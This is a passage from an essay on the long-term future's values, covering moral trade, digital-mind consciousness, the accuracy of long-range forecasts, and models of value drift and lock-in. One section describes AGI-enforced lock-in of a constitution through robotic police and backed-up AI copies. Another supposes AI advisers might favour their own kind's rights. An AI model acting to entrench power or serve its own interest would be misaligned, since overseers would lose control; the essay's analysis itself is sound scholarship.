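They would need to agree on all 30 questions only if every answer made a large difference to how good the future is. On an easygoing moral view, two people could disagree about many of these questions and both be delighted with the result. Some people expect that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to that of a six-year-old who is sure that he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

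Carlsmith questions whether even one person's reflection has a single correct result. He imagines meeting a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This other self shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he has no concept for. As far as this self can explain, the patterns aren't conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and his other self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about.

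He also gives a more everyday example. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist. Ideal reflection might include reading the novel, if it is a source of insight, or avoiding it, if it is a kind of brainwashing. A realist can say that which it is depends on whether egoism is true. An anti-realist has no such truth to appeal to, so two equally capable advisers could choose different procedures and report different "idealised values" for the same person without either making an error.

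This is a problem for the 70% essay's claim that realists and anti-realists should reach much the same conclusions. The essay argues that a good enough AI could find out what we would value if we were smarter and had unlimited time. That may be true for one person and one way of idealising their values, but the claim also requires most people's idealised values to be similar.

We have no reason to expect a realist and an anti-realist to be equally hopeful that moral error would be corrected. To illustrate with invented numbers, a realist might give advisers an 80% chance of finding the moral truth and powerful people a 20% chance of adopting it, for a total of 16%. An anti-realist might be 90% sure that advisers could work out her idealised values, but think there is only a 10% chance that most powerful people's idealised values resemble hers and a 60% chance that they would follow them,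 for a total of about 5%. With other numbers, the anti-realist could be more hopeful than the realist. For example, she has little need for agreement if she mainly wants her friends and family to live well and the future not to be terrible.

The essay also says that idealised human values are unlikely to diverge on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to leave space barren or fill it with happy lives. I find this hard to accept, because philosophers have argued for decades about the value of creating happy people, and they are among the people who have reflected on it most.

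### Moral trade

A good future may not require most people to have the right values, if those who do can make deals with the rest. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord points out that two people with different moral views can exchange goods or promises and both think the world has improved. For example, a vegetarian who doesn't care what software she uses could give up proprietary programs for a year in return for a campaigner against proprietary software giving up meat.

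Such deals already happen. In 1987, the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia agreed to protect part of the Amazon. According to Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, more than 140 similar swaps have followed. Pelc also surveyed about 4,300 Americans on deals between opponents. For example, a Democrat and a Republican who were each about to donate to their own side could both give the money to an animal shelter instead. Large majorities were open to the idea. People with stronger views were less willing, and the most common practical worry was that the other side would cheat. When Pelc tried to make such deals seem normal by mentioning that legislators trade votes, people became less willing. It is also much easier to support a deal in a survey than to make a real concession.

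A small minority could achieve a lot this way. In the kind society, suppose that treating every digital mind decently would take 1% of all resources, and that the owners don't care either way. A minority with 2% of resources could provide all of that and keep half of what it had. In a larger bargain that Forethought imagines, most people turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and a few total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, so each side gets nearly everything it wants.

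Trade works best when people want different things. Forethought suggests that some groups may care about habitable planets and others about beautiful regions of space, or some about our own solar system and others about distant galaxies. Some may want benefits soon while others can wait, and some may accept risks that others won't. Two groups can also share the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. Trade also requires trust, but advanced AI might make contracts unbreakable. It might also find deals no human would think of.

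These gains mostly disappear when several groups want unlimited resources. A group that values every extra galaxy as much as the last will want a lot in return for giving one up, and if its idea of the best use is very specific, there may be no useful compromise. Bargaining can be even harder between groups with similar views. Two groups devoted to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

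If the correct moral view values additional resources without limit, its supporters' share of the future will be roughly the share of resources they own before trading. Forethought guesses that altruists' share of the people who want unlimited resources will be about ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of that group. If they were as rich as the others in the group, they would secure about 1% of the possible value, but only if they all agreed on the correct view.

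The timing of a bargain matters too. People who want little more than a comfortable life might give up distant galaxies for very little today. Once they are all enormously rich, their remaining desires may be ones that nothing can satisfy.

Threats are a more disturbing problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob pays her. In the kind society, owners who learned that a minority would pay to end digital suffering could threaten to create more of it. Bob loses resources if he pays, and animals suffer if he refuses and Alice carries out her threat. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, which puts them at a disadvantage.

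Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things. If a unit of resources spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the value of the future is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. A law against threats might help, but existing laws don't ban every kind, and Forethought doubts that all sides would accept a stable legal system that banned them all.

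The table gives Forethought's verdict on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, depending on which moral view is correct.

| The correct view of value | People carry out some threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on goods minus bads; bads don't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit on goods minus bads; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
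| Separate limits for goods and bads | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit; bads don't weigh much more | Unlikely, unless compatible with rival views | Unlikely, unless compatible with rival views |
| No upper limit; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The verdict on the view with separate limits looks too hopeful for the case without threats. *No Easy Eutopia* explained that, on this view, misusing one part in 10²² of the reachable stars could prevent the future from being mostly great. Misery caused by carelessness would do as much damage as misery caused by extortion, so even without threats, trade would have to remove practically all of it.

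Trade also can't help if nobody with the right values has anything to trade. Suppose 1% of people have the right values and rulers are chosen at random. A dictator then has a 1% chance of having those values. A ruling group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one person with them, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes at least one. People who seize power are unlikely to be a random sample, so a dictator's real chance could be lower. Even when many people share power, a majority could ban what a minority values most. For example, it might forbid anyone to settle other galaxies because it finds the idea distasteful.

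These arguments have changed at least one estimate. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after meeting some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after studying them more closely. That is more than five times his original estimate, but he still expects most of the possible value to be lost.

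### Minds that nobody can observe

Reflection and trade can protect digital minds only if people know which of them can suffer. You infer another person's consciousness from how they behave and how similar their brain is to yours. A digital mind might behave like a person without having anything like a brain, or suffer without being able to show it.

The 70% essay gives about a 20% chance that we will never work out which creatures are conscious. Its author expects future scientists to measure how the intensity of human experience varies with brain activity, and to build a theory from the results. He also imagines technology that would let a person feel what it is like to be a fly or a digital mind.

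The experiments are limited because they start from humans. A theory on which only living neurons can produce consciousness and one on which any system performing the right computations is conscious could both fit every measurement of every human brain and still imply different things about every digital mind. Using a device to give a volunteer a fly's experience has a similar flaw, because if the volunteer felt nothing, we couldn't tell whether flies feel nothing or the device didn't work.

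The essay has a better argument that digital minds are at least possible. In it, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. If her consciousness faded as they worked, she would go on describing vivid colours and sounds while experiencing less and less. That would be very odd, so perhaps her consciousness wouldn't fade. This is a fairly good reason to attribute consciousness to a machine that copies a human brain neuron by neuron, but a much weaker one for software with a completely different design.

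AI advisers might not settle the matter either. They could understand every physical detail of a digital mind and still be unsure whether it felt anything. If they said that digital minds were conscious and deserved protection, they might be talking about themselves, and people who profited from digital labour would point out the conflict of interest.

If there is a 10% chance that a kind of software can suffer, protecting it is worthwhile whenever the burden of doing so is less than a tenth of the harm it would suffer if it were conscious. A cautious society could therefore avoid most cruelty without ever learning which software can suffer, so a 20% chance of permanent ignorance implies a smaller chance of disaster.

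Caution helps less against the opposite mistake. A civilisation could fill billions of galaxies with digital minds that it believed were blissful, when none of them felt anything. It would have lost almost everything a total utilitarian cares about, and nobody would ever find out. It could hedge by giving some of those galaxies to biological people, whose consciousness hardly anyone doubts, but it could then support far fewer lives.

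## How accurate long-range forecasts of social change have been

Estimating whether future people will take moral advice from machines, or protect minds they can't observe, means forecasting social change. Nobody has scored a forecast quite like these. The nearest evidence comes from predictions about weapons, borders, opinions and inventions, which researchers later checked for accuracy.

The best-known research of this kind is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts from experts in the late 1980s and 1990s. In his early results, the experts' accuracy beyond five years had fallen towards chance but was still well above it, though many people concluded that they did no better than chance. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics ten years ahead, apart from obvious things such as "there will be conflicts". But when he published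 his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself one, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders, such as a secession from Canada or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. Fifteen forecasters specialized in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes or secession. The rest were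 well-educated generalists.

The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of being right. They wanted questions harder than whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb but easier than who would be the American president in 25 years, so they used subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases change in that time. They compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who can tell which houses are in danger of sliding down a hill even though she can't predict the day it will happen.

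One way to score such forecasts is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons than to a randomly chosen country that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gave 70% to Pakistan and 30% to North Korea, which both acquired them, and 50% to Iran, 10% to Japan and 0% to Brazil, which didn't. She ranked five of the six possible pairs correctly, with Iran above North Korea her only mistake, so her AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

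In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors report that the proliferation specialists' AUC fell only slightly, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25. The generalists' AUC at 25 years was 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25, and the specialists had no advantage.

The AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank by probability, so a forecaster who halved all her probabilities would keep the same score. The Brier score depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. The table gives the results for the 25-year forecasts.

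| Forecasters | Average forecast for changes that happened | Average forecast for changes that didn't | Brier score | Brier score from always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Generalists on proliferation | 52% | 13% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Generalists on borders | 41% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

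The base rate in the last column is how often changes happened over those 25 years. Nobody could have known it in advance, so beating it is impressive, and the proliferation specialists halved its error. They also gave lower probabilities than the generalists to the countries that stayed non-nuclear, so they weren't just giving every country a higher probability.

One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, suggests that expertise helps most when a process is regular enough to predict but not so regular that everyone can predict it. Building a bomb requires particular materials, skills and motives, and a specialist can check whether a country has them. Borders change for varied local reasons, so someone who understands Sudan may know little about Kosovo. Moral change looks more like border change. Abolition, votes for women and gay rights each had their own causes, and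 nobody has a list of conditions for predicting the next such change.

The proliferation result also rests on only three events: India, Pakistan and North Korea going nuclear. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought the risk was 3% had to put zero. Of all the answers, 65% were zero. The main significance tests count each country's 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts as separate cases, although a country that goes nuclear within five years has also done so within 25. This makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it can be with only three such countries.

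Luck also affects forecasters' scores. On average, the specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, and the generalists gave it 46%. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if Iran had acquired them, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. It shrank a little but remained when they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had done so too.

On nuclear war, the specialists' success is harder to interpret. In 1997 they put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, against the generalists' 13%, and they scored better because there was no war. But if the true risk had been 5% *a year*, the world would still have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 25 years. We can't tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same figures, 40% and 42%, so a reader's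 estimate for that period would be nearly the same whichever group they trusted.

### Attitudes over a single year

Those forecasts were about governments. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes two tournaments that tested how well social scientists predict changes in opinion and feeling. In the first, 86 teams predicted monthly figures for the United States from May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose among twelve measures, including support for the main parties, political polarisation, life satisfaction, and bias about race and gender. Every team received more than three years of past figures. In the second, held halfway through the year, 120 teams, some of them returning, predicted the remaining six months.

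The organisers compared the teams with three simple methods that use no knowledge of society. The first takes the average of past figures, the second starts from the latest figure and adds random changes of the usual size, and the third extends a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three methods on only one of the twelve measures. In the second tournament, they beat all three on five measures, but the straight line's error on polarisation was about half theirs. Even the five best teams on each measure were less accurate than the straight line roughly half the time.

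The organisers also gave the data from the first tournament to 802 members of the public. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of gender bias, but not on the other eight, which included every measure of racial bias.

Teams that used past data forecast more accurately than the roughly half that relied on theory or intuition alone. In the first tournament, the teams that used no data were no more accurate than the public. Simple models beat complicated ones. Teams also did better if a member had published research on the subject or had taken part in a forecasting competition before, but more confident teams were no more accurate. All these differences were small. Team characteristics and methods together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and the measure a team was trying to predict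 explained much more.

The tournament covered an unusual year. It began early in the pandemic, a few weeks before the police killing of George Floyd set off nationwide protests. Many of the measures jumped and then drifted back towards their old levels, so the teams' errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six. Teams that forecast the last six months again in the autumn, with six more months of data, did better than they had in May. But the scientists who revised their forecasts did no better than teams that had just joined.

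Grossmann and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results. Social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups, and what they learn there may not apply to whole societies. Their training emphasises explaining what has happened, and many never learn to forecast. They may also overestimate how much laboratory effects matter outside the laboratory.

These results are less discouraging about predictions over decades than they may seem. Suppose support for some moral view rises by one percentage point a year, but the monthly figures fluctuate by two points. Over a year, a forecaster who correctly understood the trend would barely beat a prediction of "the same as last month", because the fluctuations would obscure a one-point rise. Over 20 years, support would rise by 20 points, and her forecast would be clearly better. Treisman gives a real example, in which the effect of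 economic development on whether countries become democratic is easier to forecast over longer periods.

But extrapolating a trend works only while the trend continues. The decline in bias on the American tests discussed earlier has recently reversed, though a forecaster who checked her record on those tests in 2020 would have had good reason to trust her method.

### Why older forecasts teach so little

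Luke Muehlhauser tried to score long-range forecasts made well before Tetlock's work for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that needed to know how far to trust its own predictions. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), his report, concludes that it is hard to learn much of value from those earlier forecasts.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check because the available records don't quite match what was forecast. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the sources researchers found for checking it counted only people aged 15 and over.

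Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether they were well calibrated. It is also hard to tell how difficult the predictions were, and a forecaster can get an excellent record by making only easy ones, such as that the population will stay above five billion. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their predictions. Even where one method did better than another, the studies were rarely designed to show why.

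Claims about the far future's values have nearly all of these faults, though some come with a probability. "Humanity's values will be slightly misaligned" is vaguer than "reliable weather forecasts", and nobody will keep the records needed to score it.

Open Philanthropy paid for a study in which Mullins (2018) set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because it treated every forecast as a prediction that something would *first* happen in about a certain year. That makes sense for forecasts of inventions but not for forecasts of population size.

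An earlier study that Mullins also worked on, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), examined nine features of a forecast that might affect its accuracy. Only two made a statistically significant difference. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to date an invention too late as too early.

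In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney quotes a bleaker conclusion from the same study, that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser doesn't find the comparison convincing. When Tetlock asked whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. It is much harder to define a random guess about a new technology, or to say how often it would be right.

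In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, because progress there followed sustained trends, but "very likely" was much too confident for most of the list. The previous sections describe no trend in values as dependable as the one in computing.

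### Predicting our own values

People seem to underestimate how much even their own values will change. The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested this in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. For example, 40-year-olds remembered changing more since they were 30 than 30-year-olds expected to change by 40.

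If people underestimate how much their own values will change, they may also underestimate how much their society's will. The tournament teams also predicted too little change on many measures, apparently because they stayed too close to the latest figures. But Tetlock's forecasters erred in both directions, slightly underestimating how often borders would change and slightly overestimating how often countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

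There are other ways to explain the gap between how much people remember changing and how much they expect to change. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it 4 or 6 in ten years. If a researcher asks her to predict her future rating, her best answer is 5. The researcher will then record a predicted change of zero, even though she is sure her rating will change by one point. Ten years later she will remember changing by one point, so she will wrongly appear to have underestimated how much she would change.

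People could also be exaggerating how much they changed in the past. For personality, the psychologists compared the answers with a study that had questioned the same people about ten years apart, and found that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. Values may be different. In the repeated interviews discussed earlier, Kiley and Vaisey found little sign of lasting change in most adults' attitudes over four years. If the same is true over ten years, people who expect their values to stay much the same may be more accurate than people who remember a large change.

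Even if the illusion is real, it concerns changes in individuals over ten years. A society's values can change completely without anyone changing their mind, as young people replace old ones. So the illusion is a reason to be suspicious of predictions that far-future values will resemble ours, but we can't infer from it how large the change will be or whether it will be for the better.

### From 25 years to thousands

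Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. In a talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, he adds that even individual examples of accurate, non-trivial predictions over such a period are very hard to find. He allows for a few possible exceptions, such as the founders of family fortunes, who may have had some idea of how their actions would affect distant heirs. But having some idea of those effects is very different from predicting what the heirs would think was right.

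Nobody has measured any forecaster's skill beyond 25 years, so any estimate for longer periods is an extrapolation. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the Brier scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them to 100 years. On these curves, forecasts about borders become as bad as answering 50% to every question after a little over 50 years, while specialists' forecasts about nuclear proliferation are still much better than that at 100 years.

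It would be unwise to rely on these curves, since each is based on only three points in time. Answering 50% to everything is also a weak benchmark. It scores 0.25, but when events have a 10% base rate, a forecaster with no skill can score 0.09 by answering 10% every time. The formula also can't be right for very long periods, because the error it predicts keeps rising towards 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who knows nothing can still score 0.25 by always answering 50%.

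The simple methods that did well over a year also become less accurate over long periods. In Tetlock's data, about 23% of the possible border changes happened within 25 years, so predicting no change was right 77% of the time. If change continued at that rate, that prediction would be right only 36% of the time after a century, and almost never after a thousand years. Over a thousand years, a forecaster could safely predict that nearly all of these borders would move at least once, but couldn't infer from that where they would be.

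Predicting that people in 10,000 years will make at least one moral mistake is as safe as Tetlock's prediction that there will be conflicts. We have no evidence that anyone can predict whether they will make a specific mistake, such as neglecting digital minds or leaving most galaxies empty.

Long periods also magnify small mistakes about risk. An event with a 10% chance in each five-year period has a 41% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ is about 0.41. Tetlock's forecasters usually raised their estimates by less than this as the period grew, though the proliferation specialists came closest to the right increase. Such mistakes become much larger over thousands of years. If a society that protects digital minds has a 1% chance per century of abandoning them, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 years, compared with about 10% if the chance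 per century is 0.1%. We could not use any record of past forecasts to decide whose estimate of such a rate to trust.

We shouldn't assume that moral philosophers would make better forecasts either. The proliferation specialists did well at predicting what they studied, and they could check their ideas against decades of news about weapons programmes. A philosopher may know a lot about which values are right without knowing which values people will come to hold. The social scientists in the tournaments did study how people think and feel, but that usually didn't help them predict it even a year ahead.

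## Why the horizon matters: drift, selection and lock-in

The weather forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain when she saw a front coming in can only give the base rate, 40%, for an October morning three years from now. That forecast is less informative but not worthless, since it depends on the climate instead of today's weather. Similarly, a forecaster of far-future values might not need to predict every change along the way if she knew how often values go wrong and how often people correct them.

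### A two-state model

An invented model shows what distance in time does to such a forecast. Suppose a civilisation's values are always either sound or wrong. Each century, sound values have a 7% chance of going wrong and wrong values have a 3% chance of coming right. If the chance that values are wrong now is *w*, the chance a century later is

0.97*w* + 0.07(1 − *w*) = 0.07 + 0.9*w*

If *w* is 0.7, this formula gives 0.7 again, so the chance stops changing once it reaches 0.7. In general, if at each step sound values go wrong with chance *a* and wrong values come right with chance *b*, the long-run chance of wrong values is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The numbers here were chosen to match the 70% essay, so the match is not evidence for its figure.

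| Centuries from now | Chance of wrong values if they are wrong today | Chance of wrong values if they are sound today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 97% | 7% |
| 10 | 80% | 46% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% |

The gap between the last two columns measures how much today's values still matter. It shrinks by a tenth every century, to 35% of its original size after ten centuries and about 0.003% after a hundred. Two people who disagree completely about whether today's values are sound should therefore give almost the same forecast for 10,000 years ahead, if they agree on the two rates.

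The long-run chance depends only on the ratio of the rates, but it takes longer to reach when both rates are low. If the rates were 0.07% and 0.03% per century, the long-run chance would still be 70%, but about 90% of today's influence would remain after a hundred centuries.

Now suppose that values can also freeze. At the start of each century, including this one, there is a chance *h* that the values people hold then will last forever. If values are wrong today, the chance that they end up wrong is 0.7 + 0.3*h*/(0.1 + 0.9*h*).

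| Chance of freezing each century | Final chance of wrong values if they are wrong today | Final chance of wrong values if they are sound today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 6% |
| 10% | 86% | 33% |
| 1% | 73% | 64% |

If values are likely to freeze soon, a forecaster needs to know who will hold power then and what they will want. Today's values hardly matter if values will keep changing for a very long time, and the forecaster needs to know the long-run rates of change instead.

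Nobody knows the long-run rates, and we may not be able to infer them from the past. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates how long historical trends will remain a useful guide. Answers from a forecasting tournament on existential risk imply a yearly chance of 0.05% to 0.7% that the world changes dramatically. At 0.2% a year, the chance that the world will still look mostly like today's is about 50% in 350 years and about two in a billion in 10,000. The paper assumes a higher rate of 2% a year, partly because less dramatic changes could also make past trends useless.

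### Drift

Value drift is gradual change in a society's values that nobody chose. Robin Hanson thinks modern societies are especially prone to it. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines the case he made in a 2024 talk, which starts from biology. Species adapt partly because some die out while others spread. Hanson thinks this selection between species matters more than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. A culture with ruinous customs used to shrink or disappear, and its neighbours took its place.

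That process needs many cultures, and some of them have to fail. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture among the world's elites. Cultures hardly ever die now because of health, wealth and peace. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, so customs have to suit conditions that keep changing. People also admire activists who push for big cultural changes, mostly for reasons unrelated to survival.

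Suppose every culture has a 5% chance per century of adopting some disastrous custom. Among a thousand independent cultures, about 50 will do so in a given century, and the other 950 can replace them. If there is only one culture, there is a 5% chance per century that everyone adopts the custom and nobody is left to replace them.

Hanson's claim about a single elite culture is in some tension with his observation that values have not converged. Both could be true, though, because the surveys that support the observation compare national averages, which might not show convergence among elites.

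More importantly, a custom can be adaptive without being good. The selection whose weakening Hanson regrets also favoured cultures that conquered and enslaved their neighbours. If selection has weakened, some cruel customs may have lost an advantage along with some useful ones.

Drift can lead to bad values even if it doesn't favour them, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose a society switches at random between ten moral codes, only one of which is sound. In the long run, it will hold a wrong code 90% of the time. If five of the codes were good enough, as they might be on an easygoing moral view, the figure would be 50%. To predict better results, a forecaster needs some reason to think that good values attract people or last longer once people adopt them.

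Drift also doesn't have to erase the influence of the present. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney describes a society whose values get one step better or worse at random in each period. If reformers move it one step up today, its expected position is one step higher at every later date. But the range of possible positions keeps widening. A society that starts three steps above zero and moves once a century has about a 62% chance of being above zero after a hundred centuries, and about 51% after ten thousand. So today's reforms could still do some good on average even after they have become almost useless for predicting whether values are sound.

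### Selection

Some groups can outgrow others even if no culture ever dies. Jim Buhler raises the possibility that a race to settle space would favour whichever values spread fastest. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this kind of uneven growth "asymmetric growth".

Suppose that 1% of the world's wealth belongs to people who care about the distant future as much as the present. They save more than others, so their wealth grows by 2% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%. They will own half of all wealth after about 470 years and more than 99% after 1,000, without having to persuade or conquer anyone.

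Birth rates could have a similar effect. A religious community of 400,000 people that doubled every 20 years would outnumber today's world population in less than 300 years. Projections like this usually fail much sooner, because children leave the community, land runs out, or growth changes the customs that made the community grow.

The winners' values need not be good. Growth favors patient people, but patient people can want almost anything. Someone who hopes to relieve suffering in the distant future has a reason to save, and so does someone who wants to build the largest possible monument to himself.

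Kindness can also slow growth. Suppose some owners in the kind society treat their digital minds decently and grow richer by 1.9% a year, while the others don't and grow richer by 2%. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the callous owners will hold over 99% of it after 5,000 years. Few people would notice the difference in any one year. The result would reverse if well-treated minds worked slightly better, and nobody knows which case is more realistic.

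Selection can make some moral errors less likely. The main worry in the 70% essay is that a civilisation will leave the reachable universe empty, and selection for expansion reduces that risk. If even a few groups want to settle other galaxies, they will end up controlling most of the resources unless somebody stops them. A total utilitarian could welcome this if the settlers and the minds they create have good lives, but selection for expansion doesn't make the neglect of digital minds any less likely.

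Growth also can't continue at these rates forever. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, wealth would multiply by about 10⁸⁶, but there are only about 10²² stars within reach. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so expansion has to slow down eventually. After that, a group can increase its share only by trading or by taking resources from others. If neither happens, each group's share at that point could become permanent, along with the influence of its values.

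### Lock-in

Hanson worries that values will drift, whereas MacAskill worries that they might stop changing. Hanson reviewed MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He agreed with most of the book, but his main disagreement was about lock-in.

MacAskill gives a fuller case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) Under this definition, a feature of society locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Society can keep changing after a lock-in, as long as the range of likely outcomes has narrowed. Values lock in globally when the set of values that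 powerful people or powerful AIs might plausibly adopt becomes much smaller.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how AGI could make a constitution last indefinitely. A world government could train an AGI to understand and want to enforce its constitution, then put the AGI in charge of robotic soldiers and police. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster would destroy them all. An AGI that keeps learning might gradually reinterpret the constitution, so the government would restart an original copy from time to time to check for changes. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution means. Two rival powers could enforce a permanent treaty in a similar way if they could inspect each other's machines.

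MacAskill expects the objection that societies have always been in flux, so there is no reason to think they will settle down now. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably but still comes to rest in a slot. The ball stops because friction slows it, though, so the comparison helps only if something would slow moral change too.

He has several candidates. Death removes rulers today, but digital minds wouldn't die, and biological people might stop ageing. People who can design new minds could choose what those minds will want, whereas children grow up to disagree with their parents. A dictator whose subjects would never wish to rebel might not need secret police. People may learn to edit their own beliefs, so a zealot could make sure that no future evidence would change his faith. Inventions that upset the balance of power would become rare once scientists had made most of the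 possible discoveries. And a government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals.

Some of these changes could lock in values without a dictator. If moral progress depends on young people questioning what they inherit, well-meaning parents could end it by choosing their children's moral views. Space settlement could also lock in each group's share of power. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would power small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy within reach. The initial division of star systems could therefore happen soon after AI speeds up technological progress.

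A government doesn't need all this technology at the start. It might secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government can stay in power this way depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to lose power eventually.

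MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI taking control from us. The two-state model can represent this crudely by giving values a 25% chance of freezing now and no chance of freezing later. Values then have about a 78% chance of ending up wrong if they are wrong today, and about a 53% chance if they are sound today.

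However, the values that get locked in might not be typical of the society. A dictator could lock in his own, and MacAskill thinks people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator could give up power or take time to reflect, but he would never have to listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

People with sound values may also be less willing to lock them in. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses about the ideal future, because they may contain errors nobody can see yet. This advice is sensible, but dangerous if only careful people follow it. Suppose that in the two-state model, wrong values have a 10% chance of being locked in each century and sound values are never locked in. Even if values are sound today, the chance that they are wrong after 10,000 years rises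 above 99%. If both kinds of values could be locked in, it would be about 33%, and if neither could, about 70%. People who want to keep moral questions open therefore also need a way to stop others from locking in answers. That might mean locking in only a few rules that protect debate and limit anyone's power.

### Past attempts at permanence

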